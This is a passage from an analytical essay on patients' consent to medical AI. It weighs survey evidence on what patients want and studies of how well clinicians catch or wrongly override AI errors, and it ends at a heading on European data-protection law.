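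Expiry dates would deal with permissions that patients have forgotten. Ruth's permission for renewals could lapse each year at her check-up, where her doctor would ask whether she still wants it. The response to the portal's closing notice suggests that a deadline makes some people look again, although 43 people out of more than 18,000 is not many. A question from a doctor would probably reach more. When the permission expires, Ruth's renewals should return to prior review. If her tablets stopped instead, she could go without treatment because she hadn't answered a form.

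Between those dates, the clinic would ask again only after a material change to the software or to her health. For Ruth, that might mean one conversation a year and an occasional message. That would not be enough for the man with heart failure, whose dose may change every week, so he would do better to agree to a range. His cardiologist might judge anything from 20 to 80 mg of his diuretic a day to be safe, and he might lower the maximum to 60 mg because higher doses keep him up at night. The agent could then adjust the dose within that range without asking, and would need approval from him or a clinician only to go outside it.

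## What patients say they want and what they choose

Each of the four positions rests partly on a guess about what patients want. The best recent evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. It surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and published the results in two parts. The first, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026), reports that 72% think it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tells them about any use of AI in their care. Only 7% think it not too important or not important at all.

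People also want more control than they think they have. In the same survey, 53% said they have little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 63% said they wanted more. Only 21% were comfortable with the say they have.

The 63% is harder to interpret than the 72%. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that people could answer that they were comfortable with how much say they have, wanted more or weren't sure. Someone who wants to refuse AI would choose "more say", but so would someone who wants a doctor to check it or who only wants to be asked first. The question also didn't mention any drawback to having more say, such as a longer wait for a human. The patient advisers whom Stein and colleagues surveyed were much more interested in being told about AI than in being able to opt out of it, so some of the 63% might accept less than a veto.

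### Which tasks people would hand over

Pew asked half its sample, 1,737 people, whether a provider should tell them when AI does each of six tasks. It also asked respondents about a partly different list of eight tasks, and whether they would accept AI doing each one on its own, accept it with a final human review, or want no AI involved. The first list did not include translation or insurance claims. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports the answers to the second question.

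| Task | Provider should tell me | Need not tell me | Who would accept AI doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule an appointment** | 56% | 33% | A solid majority, most often with human review |
| **Order prescription refills** | 64% | 25% | 86% of upper-income and 59% of lower-income adults, alone or with review |
| **Explain lab results** | 80% | 11% | About half or more, with human review |
| **Analyse medical scans** | 81% | 10% | About half or more, with human review |
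| **Make a diagnosis** | 81% | 10% | Very few, if AI acts alone |
| **Translate for a patient** | – | – | 26% alone, 52% with human review; 12% want no AI |
| **Decide insurance claims** | – | – | 5% alone; 46% want no AI |

These figures come closest to describing a whole population's preferences task by task. They show that people distinguish between tasks and that no single setting suits everyone. If a hospital had a human check every AI translation, it would satisfy the 52% who want that and probably most of the 26% who would accept AI alone, unless the check made them wait. The 12% who want no AI would still be unhappy. Human review is therefore a good default, but there is still a case for letting some patients choose differently.

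Some of the opposition to AI deciding insurance claims may come from distrust of insurers. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a news summary of the second part, at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies, AI companies or the government would handle AI in health care, compared with 25% for doctors.

Pew's figure for refills probably refers to a different task from the one in Utah's pilot. Its question about telling patients described the task as ordering refills from a pharmacy, which Yam and colleagues class as behind-the-scenes administration. If Ruth's doctor has already authorised a year of tablets, ordering the next box is clerical work. Utah's software is meant to decide whether she should have another supply at all, and presumably more than 64% of people would want to know about that.

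Pew's published tasks do not include changing a dose. A poll of 1,000 US adults in May 2026, which Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports, came closer. Respondents picked the tasks for which they would trust only a human provider and not an AI agent:

- 62.9% picked adjusting their medicines;
- 53.3% picked telling them whether a medicine is necessary;
- 50.9% picked interpreting their lab data, medication or health records;
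- 31.8% picked dietary advice.

The other 37% would not necessarily let software change their doses. The question contrasted a human with an AI agent, so people who wanted AI to propose a change and a doctor to approve it had no good answer. Ruth, who wants that, might well have picked "adjusting your medicines" and been counted as someone who trusts only humans.

Income also makes a large difference. Yam and colleagues found that, for all eight tasks, people with the lowest incomes were less open to AI than those with the highest. This complicates the argument that AI will help people who have trouble seeing a doctor, because poorer patients are more likely to have that trouble. Some may suspect that they will get AI in place of a doctor, while richer patients get both. Pew's figures can't confirm this, but it would explain why the group with the most to gain from cheap care is less enthusiastic.

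### Why one poll finds discomfort and another finds comfort

Pew also asked how people would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. 60% said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable and 10% were not sure (Pasquini, 2026, *Appendix*).

About two weeks later, Gallup, another large American polling organisation, seemed to find the opposite. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of US adults are comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician can review and override them. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% of primary care clinicians think patients are comfortable with AI making such decisions, about 20 percentage points below the share of patients who say they are.

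The two polls are compatible because the Gallup result applies to AI that a clinician can overrule, a safeguard that Pew's question did not mention. A patient who worries that her doctor will accept whatever the software suggests could be uncomfortable with her doctor using AI, but comfortable if a clinician could overrule it. Pew's figures on translation show a similar pattern, with twice as many people accepting AI with a human's final review as accepting it alone.

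Gallup found more comfort with AI than Pew did, even though its poll gave AI a larger role. Gallup asked about AI that makes the decision, while Pew asked about a doctor who uses AI, which sounds like AI making a recommendation. The difference in results suggests that people care less about who makes the first decision than about whether a clinician can change it. This is only suggestive, because the polls used different samples and questions. A proper test would give each wording to a random half of one sample.

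Summaries of a poll can further blur the difference between AI that advises and AI that decides. The title of Thompson (2026), *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, refers to decisions, but the article describes Gallup's respondents as comfortable with AI "weighing in" on their care, which means giving advice.

Gallup's condition also doesn't specify what the clinician has to do. A clinician who can review a decision may never look at it. Someone who agreed to the condition might have been picturing review before a decision takes effect, but review afterward, as in the second phase of Utah's pilot, would arguably meet it as well. The condition also covers only override by clinicians. A patient may be reassured that her doctor can overrule the software and still want to be able to overrule it herself, and the headline result doesn't measure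 how many patients do.

A third survey found even less discomfort, which shows how much results can depend on who answers. Saasouh, Ghanem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of patient and physician sentiment on artificial intelligence use*, asked 760 patients in early 2024 how comfortable they were with reliance on AI systems "for medical decision-making support". About 10% of patients or fewer chose each of the three answers that expressed discomfort. Some of the difference from Pew is probably due to the question, because "support" implies that a clinician stays in charge and the seven-point scale had a neutral midpoint for people without a strong view.

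The sample is a bigger problem. The researchers recruited random internet users who agreed to take a survey, and 62% of the patients were men, who are more comfortable with medical AI in Pew's data too (36%, against 24% of women). A third of all respondents in the analysis said they were physicians, although physicians make up well under 1% of American adults. Unless recruitment reached doctors far more often than other people, many respondents may have answered carelessly. Pew recruits its panel by sampling addresses and weights the results to match the population, so its 60% deserves much more trust.

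### What lies behind the discomfort

People are less worried that AI will harm their health than one might expect from the 60%. They split almost evenly on whether its use will lead to better health outcomes (37%) or worse ones (36%), with 26% expecting little difference. They are much more pessimistic about its effects on privacy and on relationships between patients and providers. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* reports that 47% expect AI to worsen those relationships and 10% expect it to improve them. 51% expect the privacy of health information to get worse, and 8% expect it to improve.

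Evidence that AI makes fewer errors would not reassure a patient who fears losing her relationship with her doctor. This counts against the argument that a right to refuse AI will become pointless as AI gets better. More people expect AI to improve access to care (31%) than to worsen it (20%), so some may think they are giving up a closer relationship with their doctor to get appointments more easily.

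It isn't clear whether people are warming to medical AI. Pew Research Center (2023) had also found six in ten uncomfortable, so that measure hasn't changed. Vaidya reports that Gallup found patients becoming more comfortable. But in a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, the share open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). Differences in the questions could explain all three results. For example, using a chatbot might make a person more comfortable with supervised AI, while reading about AI's failures might make her less open to AI in general.

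Although the average in Pew's data stayed steady, the views of younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to worse health outcomes rose from 29% to 45%. Among people aged 65 and over, the share who expect better outcomes rose by 8 points to 42%. Older people are now more likely to be comfortable with their doctor using AI (34%, compared with 23% of people under 30).

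Yet Wolters Kluwer's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* reports that patients aged 55 and over are generally less comfortable than younger ones with specific uses of AI, such as helping to answer their emails. Wolters Kluwer publishes the medical reference UpToDate and has a commercial interest in the subject, which is a reason for some caution. But the two surveys may both be right, since a young person can fear AI in diagnosis and not mind it drafting emails. Either way, a clinic that guessed a patient's preferences from her age would often be wrong, and asking her takes less than a minute.

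### From comfort to choices

Telling a pollster that you are comfortable or uncomfortable with something is different from agreeing to it or refusing it. AI note-taking is a good example of the difference. The software listens to a visit and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign, so it has very little autonomy. But it records a private conversation, so the patient's decision is mostly about data.

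In Pew's survey, 72% said a provider should tell them when AI takes notes during an appointment, which is fewer than said so for diagnosis but more than for refills. Most people also say they would accept AI note-taking. In an earlier Ohio State survey of 1,006 people, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *How Americans view AI's role in healthcare*, 70% were comfortable with AI handling the notes. Wolters Kluwer gives a figure of 73%.

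The remaining 27–30% would not necessarily refuse. A patient whose own doctor asks her in the consulting room, plainly hoping she will agree, may not want to begin the visit by being difficult. Some of the people who were comfortable in the survey might also say no when the subject is their drinking or their marriage. These effects would push the refusal rate in opposite directions, and a comfort survey cannot show which is larger. To find out, a clinic would have to count how many patients it asked and how many declined. A clinic that only put up a poster in the waiting room would record almost no refusals, because it would not have asked anyone.

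The doctor's wording probably also affects whether patients agree. She could ask, "Do you mind if I use something that helps me with my notes?" She could also explain that the same product will record the whole conversation, that an outside company will process the recording, and that saying no will not affect the patient's care. More patients would probably agree to the first request, because it mentions a benefit and doesn't mention the recording, but they would be agreeing to less than the clinic might later assume. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of informed consent unless the clinic also reports what its staff said.

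The same problem would be worse for autonomous AI actions. A single service could be described as "We can renew your tablets faster" or as "software will decide whether you should keep taking this drug, and no doctor will look at it first".

People do already make one kind of choice about medical AI on a large scale, which is to consult it themselves. In Pew's June survey, 51% of adults said they use AI chatbots. Of those users:

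- 50% use them to work out what is causing their symptoms;
- 44% use them to get information about treatments;
- 39% use them to help understand lab results;
- 29% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider.

About a quarter of all adults ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and about 15% ask one whether to seek care. No clinician reviews the answers. Among people who use chatbots for health, 46% call the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% call it somewhat helpful.

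The 60% who are uncomfortable with their doctors using AI and the quarter who ask chatbots about symptoms could be largely different people. But even someone in both groups need not be inconsistent. She decides when to ask a chatbot, how much to tell it and whether to believe it, but she may have no control over these things when her doctor consults one, and may not even know about it. Her behaviour fits better with wanting more control over how AI is used than with wanting it used less.

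People's use of chatbots for health questions is evidence only about AI recommendations. A person who asks a chatbot whether her rash looks serious still makes every decision herself, so her willingness to ask is weak evidence of whether she would let it order a cream.

### What happens when people set detailed permissions

Surveys ask people to rate one thing at a time, but a patient with granular consent would have to work through a set of choices, and might find that she wanted fewer of them. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with seven heart patients aged 55 to 74. Their choices were about sharing health data for care and research, not about AI actions.

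The researchers first held a workshop with five experts, who wanted patients to see how long others would keep their data and to find their choices grouped by purpose. They then built two versions of a consent screen for a smartphone:

- **The single-step version** put recipients and purposes together on one screen. A patient could not specify which recipient got which data.
- **The multi-step version** spread the choices over several screens and let her match particular data to particular recipients.

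Every patient tried both versions, in varying order, while thinking aloud. They then rated each version for ease of use, effort and how much control it gave them, said how willing they were to share data, and took part in an interview.

The two versions' ratings did not differ significantly. Patients found both easy to use, and their average willingness to share was 5 out of 7 for both. They felt slightly more in control with the single-step version (5.62, against 4.86 for the multi-step one), although it gave them less control. But with seven people, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant, so the ratings can't show that the two designs are equally good.

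In the interviews, most patients still preferred the multi-step version. One found it slower but easier to revise and control. Another said it "requires time and attention". Pakianathan and colleagues call this a control-burden paradox and conclude that patients prefer "better control but with lesser choices".

The two wishes seem to conflict, but the patients' comments suggest how a clinic could satisfy both. Patients wanted detailed control over recipients they distrusted, such as insurers and government agencies. One said that the word "authorities" sounded like the police. They were happy to use shortcuts for doctors and researchers. They wanted a few detailed questions about the things that worried them rather than a long list of equally detailed ones.

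If the same holds for AI actions, a clinic could begin with one safe default for everything, such as prior review, and then ask Ruth whether she wants anything treated differently. It should not show her forty tasks with a switch beside each. Ruth could give her three instructions in about the time it takes to read them. However, this inference from choices about data to choices about AI actions might fail, because the heart patients knew whom they distrusted. A patient who has never thought about dose changes may not know that they deserve more of her attention than appointment reminders do, so the clinic would have to point out the riskier tasks.

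The patients wanted to see more of how AI used their data and to have more control over it. They thought AI was already everywhere in health care and were unsure how it worked or how developers used their data to train it. One felt "powerless", and several wanted the consent process to disclose AI use at the start. All seven had tracked their own health for more than a year and were willing to share data, so they were probably more at ease with technology than most people their age. Less confident patients might find the extra screens more burdensome and less helpful.

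The patients in the study also used a prototype and responded to an invented scenario, so nobody's data went to an insurer and nobody had to come back to change a setting. Biobanks and genetic studies that use dynamic consent have tested on a far larger scale whether people come back to change their settings, and few participants ever did.

### Opinions about something people may not have noticed

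When Pew asked whether any provider had ever used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. People with a postgraduate degree were about as likely to be unsure (48%) as those with a high school diploma or less (46%). Of those who said yes, only 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how their provider had used it.

Most answers about medical AI are therefore based on what people imagine it to be. One respondent may picture a robot surgeon and another a spelling checker, and both can say they are uncomfortable. Some of the 37% who said no have probably had a scan that software helped to read. If they knew, their opinion of medical AI might improve because nothing had gone wrong, or worsen because nobody had told them.

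The uncertainty hardly weakens the case for disclosure, since disclosure would address patients' lack of knowledge. It weakens claims about vetoes and required review much more, because these depend on how people would weigh delays or costs they have never faced. The surveys are good enough to rule out the claims that patients don't care whether their doctors use AI and that most want none of it. They also support making human review the default for consequential tasks. They can't show how many patients would still insist on a human if it meant waiting three weeks.

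Utah could provide evidence of what patients choose. Once Doctronic's software there starts to act alone, each request for a doctor's review will be a real choice about an autonomous AI action. The state could publish how many patients ask for a review, for which drugs, how prominently Doctronic showed them the option and how long they then waited. The rate would probably underestimate demand elsewhere, because people who sign up for an AI renewal service are presumably more comfortable with AI than most, but it would still be better evidence than another survey question about comfort.

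## Whether human review protects patients, and what it costs

Patients who want a clinician to check what AI does in their care presumably expect the clinician to catch its mistakes. Clinicians catch some mistakes but let many through, and they sometimes overrule AI that was right. The value of a right to prior review depends on how often each happens.

Nearly all the evidence concerns AI recommendations, usually about a diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, found that they mostly measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. We can only infer that a doctor who overlooks a wrong diagnosis in an experiment might also overlook a wrong dose that software is about to send to a pharmacy.

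### AI alone, doctors alone and the two together

In October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that gives a language model several roles, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging assumptions. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On emergency department admissions, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

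The cases were simulated. Both the AI and the physicians started with a brief description of the patient, then had to ask questions and order tests. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains that a second language model used the case file to answer questions and provide test results. If someone ordered a test that the real patient never had, this model made up a plausible result.

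In that setup, the physicians couldn't examine anyone or notice that a patient was playing down her drinking. Nobody had to wait three days for a result or put a frail person through a biopsy. None of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. A generalist would also often refer cases like the journal's to a specialist, and the researchers expect a smaller gap between the system and specialists. Microsoft plans to test the system in a Boston hospital.

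The study compared AI with doctors working separately, so it doesn't measure how well doctors review AI's answers. A doctor who solves 36% of such cases may still be able to correct a system that solves 83%, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, a doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can look it up once the software suggests it, and see whether it fits the patient.

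*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to do better by designing the software to collaborate with doctors. In a trial with 70 clinicians, the software compared its own assessment with the doctor's and wrote a commentary on where they differed.

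| | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Doctors with ordinary resources** | 75% |
| **Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion** | 82% |
| **Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first** | 85% |
| **AI alone** | 87% or 90% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone and the results section gives 87%. The figure comes from only 30 answers, and the difference between the AI and the teams was not statistically significant.)

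The doctors clearly did better with the software than without it, but it isn't clear that they did better than the software alone. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), results like these contradict what it calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, also found that human-AI teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed a finished case to the other. This is discouraging for prior review, which usually involves such a hand-off.

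The closest test of prior review is Google's *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). A system called g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients without giving them individual advice, then wrote up the case with a diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor could edit all of this, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

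Across 60 scenarios, the final decisions were better when g-AMIE prepared the case than when early-career doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants did so under the same restrictions. Reviewing g-AMIE's work also took doctors less time than full consultations had taken in earlier studies. But a doctor reviewed every case in all the groups, so the comparison reflects the quality of the drafts more than the value of the review. Vedadi and colleagues also say the study probably underestimates the clinicians in the comparison groups, who were working in an unfamiliar way.

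### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Average scores don't show how often reviewers make each kind of mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists or other doctors working in dermatology, answered exam-style questions about skin disease. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own.

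The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician did not adopt the AI's answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). The physicians were therefore about as likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong as to reject a good correction, and their accuracy still improved because the AI was usually right.

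Showing reviewers the AI's sources made its wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. Explanations may not help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

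Other researchers have planted errors in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases each and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given advice without added errors, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The lower score includes the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large. About 70% of each group used the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

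*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays) in which the effect was larger still. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

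These experiments used far more errors than a clinic would tolerate, so reviewers may perform differently in practice. Doctors could catch a larger share of errors if they are less rushed and know their patients, or a smaller share because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

Evidence from routine paperwork suggests that doctors often miss AI errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75% of the doctors found the drafts safe. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

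Human review had better results in a trial of AI for lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists adopted its error, with potential harm to the patient, in 12. If those 12 all came from the 120, the pathologists adopted only a tenth of its errors. They had the tissue image and were experts in reading it, which is more than a doctor has when she approves a renewal from a chatbot's summary.

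*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that checked doctors' notes for signs of copying from the AI's assessments and found none. This is encouraging, but the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

Clinicians can also ignore good advice from AI. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the team, proposes having AI read the cases it is confident about while clinicians read the rest and consult AI only when they are unsure. A patient who insisted on prior review for everything would be opting out of this arrangement and might get a less accurate reading.

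### When review adds more errors than it removes

The balance between the errors that human review fixes and the errors it adds changes as AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that software decides 10,000 prescription renewals and wrongly approves 1% of them, for drugs the patient should no longer take. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors and wrongly reverses 0.5% of the correct decisions would fix 60 errors and add about 50 (0.5% of 9,900).

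| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 100 | 60 | about 50 | about 90 |
| **0.5%** | 50 | 30 | about 50 | about 70 |
| **0.05%** | 5 | 3 | about 50 | about 52 |

In the second row, review raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 70. As the software improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch but no fewer correct decisions to reverse by mistake. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *r* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. With these figures, the AI's error rate must be above about 0.83% for review to reduce wrong decisions.

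A count of decisions leaves out how harmful each mistake is. A wrongly approved blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed, while a wrongly delayed blood pressure tablet usually means a phone call and a few days' wait. If a dangerous renewal is ten times as harmful as a needless delay, then at an error rate of 0.5% the 30 errors caught count for 300 and the 50 delays for 50, so review is clearly worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile only when the software makes fewer than about one error in 1,200 renewals.

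How harmful a delay is compared with a wrong approval depends on the drug. Someone who runs out of a blood thinner because a reviewer wanted more information could have a stroke, so for that drug a delay may be nearly as bad as a wrong approval. Whether a reviewer does more good than harm could therefore also vary by drug.

The assumed reviewer may also be too good. A reviewer who caught only a third of errors, like Biro's doctors, would fix 33 in the first row and still add about 50. And needless reversals may be far more common than 0.5%. In Utah's pilot, the first doctor held back about 6% of the software's recommended renewals that a second doctor then thought appropriate. At that rate, a reviewer would delay nearly 600 safe renewals to catch 60 unsafe ones, and even the tenfold weighting would only just justify it. (The second doctor may sometimes have been the one who was wrong.)

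Ruth's instructions seem quite sensible given this. She gains little from review of renewals of a steady dose of her blood pressure tablets, because an error is unlikely and she would rather not risk a delay. But a change of dose has already made her faint once, and a reviewer who knew that could prevent it happening again.

### What makes review more than a signature

The same doctor might catch most errors under good conditions and hardly any under bad ones. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions in a 2026 commentary, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises. For a change to Ruth's dose, they would mean something like this:

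- Knowledge: the reviewer knows what the software is bad at, for example that it reads blood pressure results but not the notes about Ruth's fainting.
- Time: the reviewer has long enough to open her record and, if necessary, ring her.
- Authority: the reviewer can reject the change without asking the vendor or a manager.
- Ability to intervene: the prescription waits in a queue until the reviewer decides.

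Ordinary clinics often fail to meet the first two. Price thinks that training will gradually help with knowledge, but that automation bias will persist and rushed clinics will leave little room for oversight (*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

Authority is harder to judge from outside, because a doctor may formally have it but face extra work and legal risk for using it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the software turns out to be right. Approving takes only one click, so a tired doctor will tend to approve. A clinic could reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason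 whether the doctor approves or overrides.

Reviewing an agent is harder than reviewing a single recommendation. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* argues that the clinician may need to know what the agent has already done, what it will do next and how to stop it. For example, a reviewer who sees only a proposed dose cannot tell whether the agent has postponed a blood test.

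Better design can help physicians review AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases, three of which included deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice looked in each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so these physicians had help from other software in checking ChatGPT's advice.

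Clinics can also measure how well their own reviewers do. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that prior review produces a record of edits, overrides and rejections. That record leaves out errors that everybody missed, and a low override rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that the doctors are inattentive. To tell the difference, a clinic could add a few known errors to the review queue, count how many the reviewers caught, and make sure none reached a patient. Patients who ask for review should be able to find out how many were caught.

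### Minutes, waiting and lost skill

Careful review can work very well, but it takes time. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a clinician with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

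Reviewing renewals in advance would be quicker, but there are many of them. At two minutes each, 10,000 renewals would take about 333 hours. The reviewer in the worked example would spend about five and a half hours for each error caught if the software is wrong 1% of the time, and 111 hours if it is wrong 0.05% of the time. A doctor could see several hundred patients in 111 hours.

Checking AI output can take longer than doing the work without AI. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context and could add to clinicians' editing. *AI Consilium* describes a patient-management trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took more time.

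Human review also makes patients wait. If a clinic's reviewers work from Monday to Friday, someone who requests a prescription renewal on Friday evening may wait until Monday for a decision the software could have made immediately. The delay is usually harmless for a patient with a week of tablets left, so prompting people to renew early would prevent much of the harm.

Doctors who rely on AI can gradually lose the skills they need to review its decisions. Yildirim mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who had relied on AI during colonoscopies became worse at spotting potential cancer risks once they had to work without it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat AI as an answer engine may never develop clinical reasoning. A hospital that wants competent reviewers in ten years will therefore have to keep some doctors practising without AI. Patients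 who refuse AI could help by giving doctors a reason to keep making decisions unaided, although few people would want to be treated just so that a doctor can practise.

### Who pays for the human pathway

Human reviewers cost money, and clinicians who provide care without AI cost more. If patients pay a fee, only the wealthy will get human checks, which would be especially unfair because people with low incomes are less open to medical AI. If the health system pays, patients who are happy with AI will wait longer so that others can avoid it. If the company that sells the software pays, it has a reason to hire few reviewers and rush them.

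A reasonable compromise would depend on why the patient wants a human. Where the AI could do serious harm and review has been shown to catch errors, the review is a safety measure, and a clinic shouldn't charge for it, just as it shouldn't charge for sterilising its instruments. Where review adds little safety and the patient just prefers a person, the clinic could offer it free but more slowly. If Ruth changed her mind and wanted a doctor to renew her blood pressure tablets, it would be fair for her to wait an extra two days.

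This assumes there are clinicians to spare. Price thinks rushed care is most common in less well-funded settings, so patients there would get the weakest reviews. According to a *Lancet* viewpoint excerpted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*, clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries already look after extraordinarily large numbers of patients. If a doctor there had to approve every AI action, doctors might approve actions they had no time to consider, or patients might get no care at all. Monitoring the software well and having humans review a few well-chosen cases would probably protect more people.

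### Accountability and trust

Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy is only part of its purpose. If a doctor approved a prescription, the patient knows who is responsible for it. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* says that patients often need a physician's oversight to trust AI, and that a physician who makes the final decision may be responsible for verifying the software's output.

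This is a good reason to have someone answerable, but not necessarily to make that person the reviewer. Toro-Tobon objects that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI's safety from developers to doctors. A doctor who has twenty seconds per case and cannot see how the software works cannot prevent most of its errors, and blaming her afterwards does not fix them. The *Lancet* viewpoint proposes moving responsibility to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. A clinic could do this by naming someone responsible for the system and compensating patients it harms, whether or not a doctor reviewed each case.

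Human review can also increase patients' trust without making them much safer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* discusses whether oversight adds anything meaningful or merely persuades people to trust AI, and describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same tool, one of which fully automates its treatment plans. Suppose a doctor at the other hospital signs each plan after a glance. Patients might well trust that hospital more, though they would be hardly any safer there. Patients who say they want human review have a right to know whether a doctor will examine the plan carefully or only glance at it before signing.

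Some patients mainly want the conversation, as Ruth does about her depression. A reviewer who never meets her cannot provide that, no matter how few mistakes the reviewer makes.

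## What European, British and Canadian law gives patients

European patients get their strongest protection from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. Most of that protection no longer applies if a clinician takes a real part in the decision, so patients have more say over autonomous AI actions than over AI recommendations. A doctor's signature after a quick glance can change a patient's legal rights, though it may do little for her safety.

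### Decisions that software makes alone

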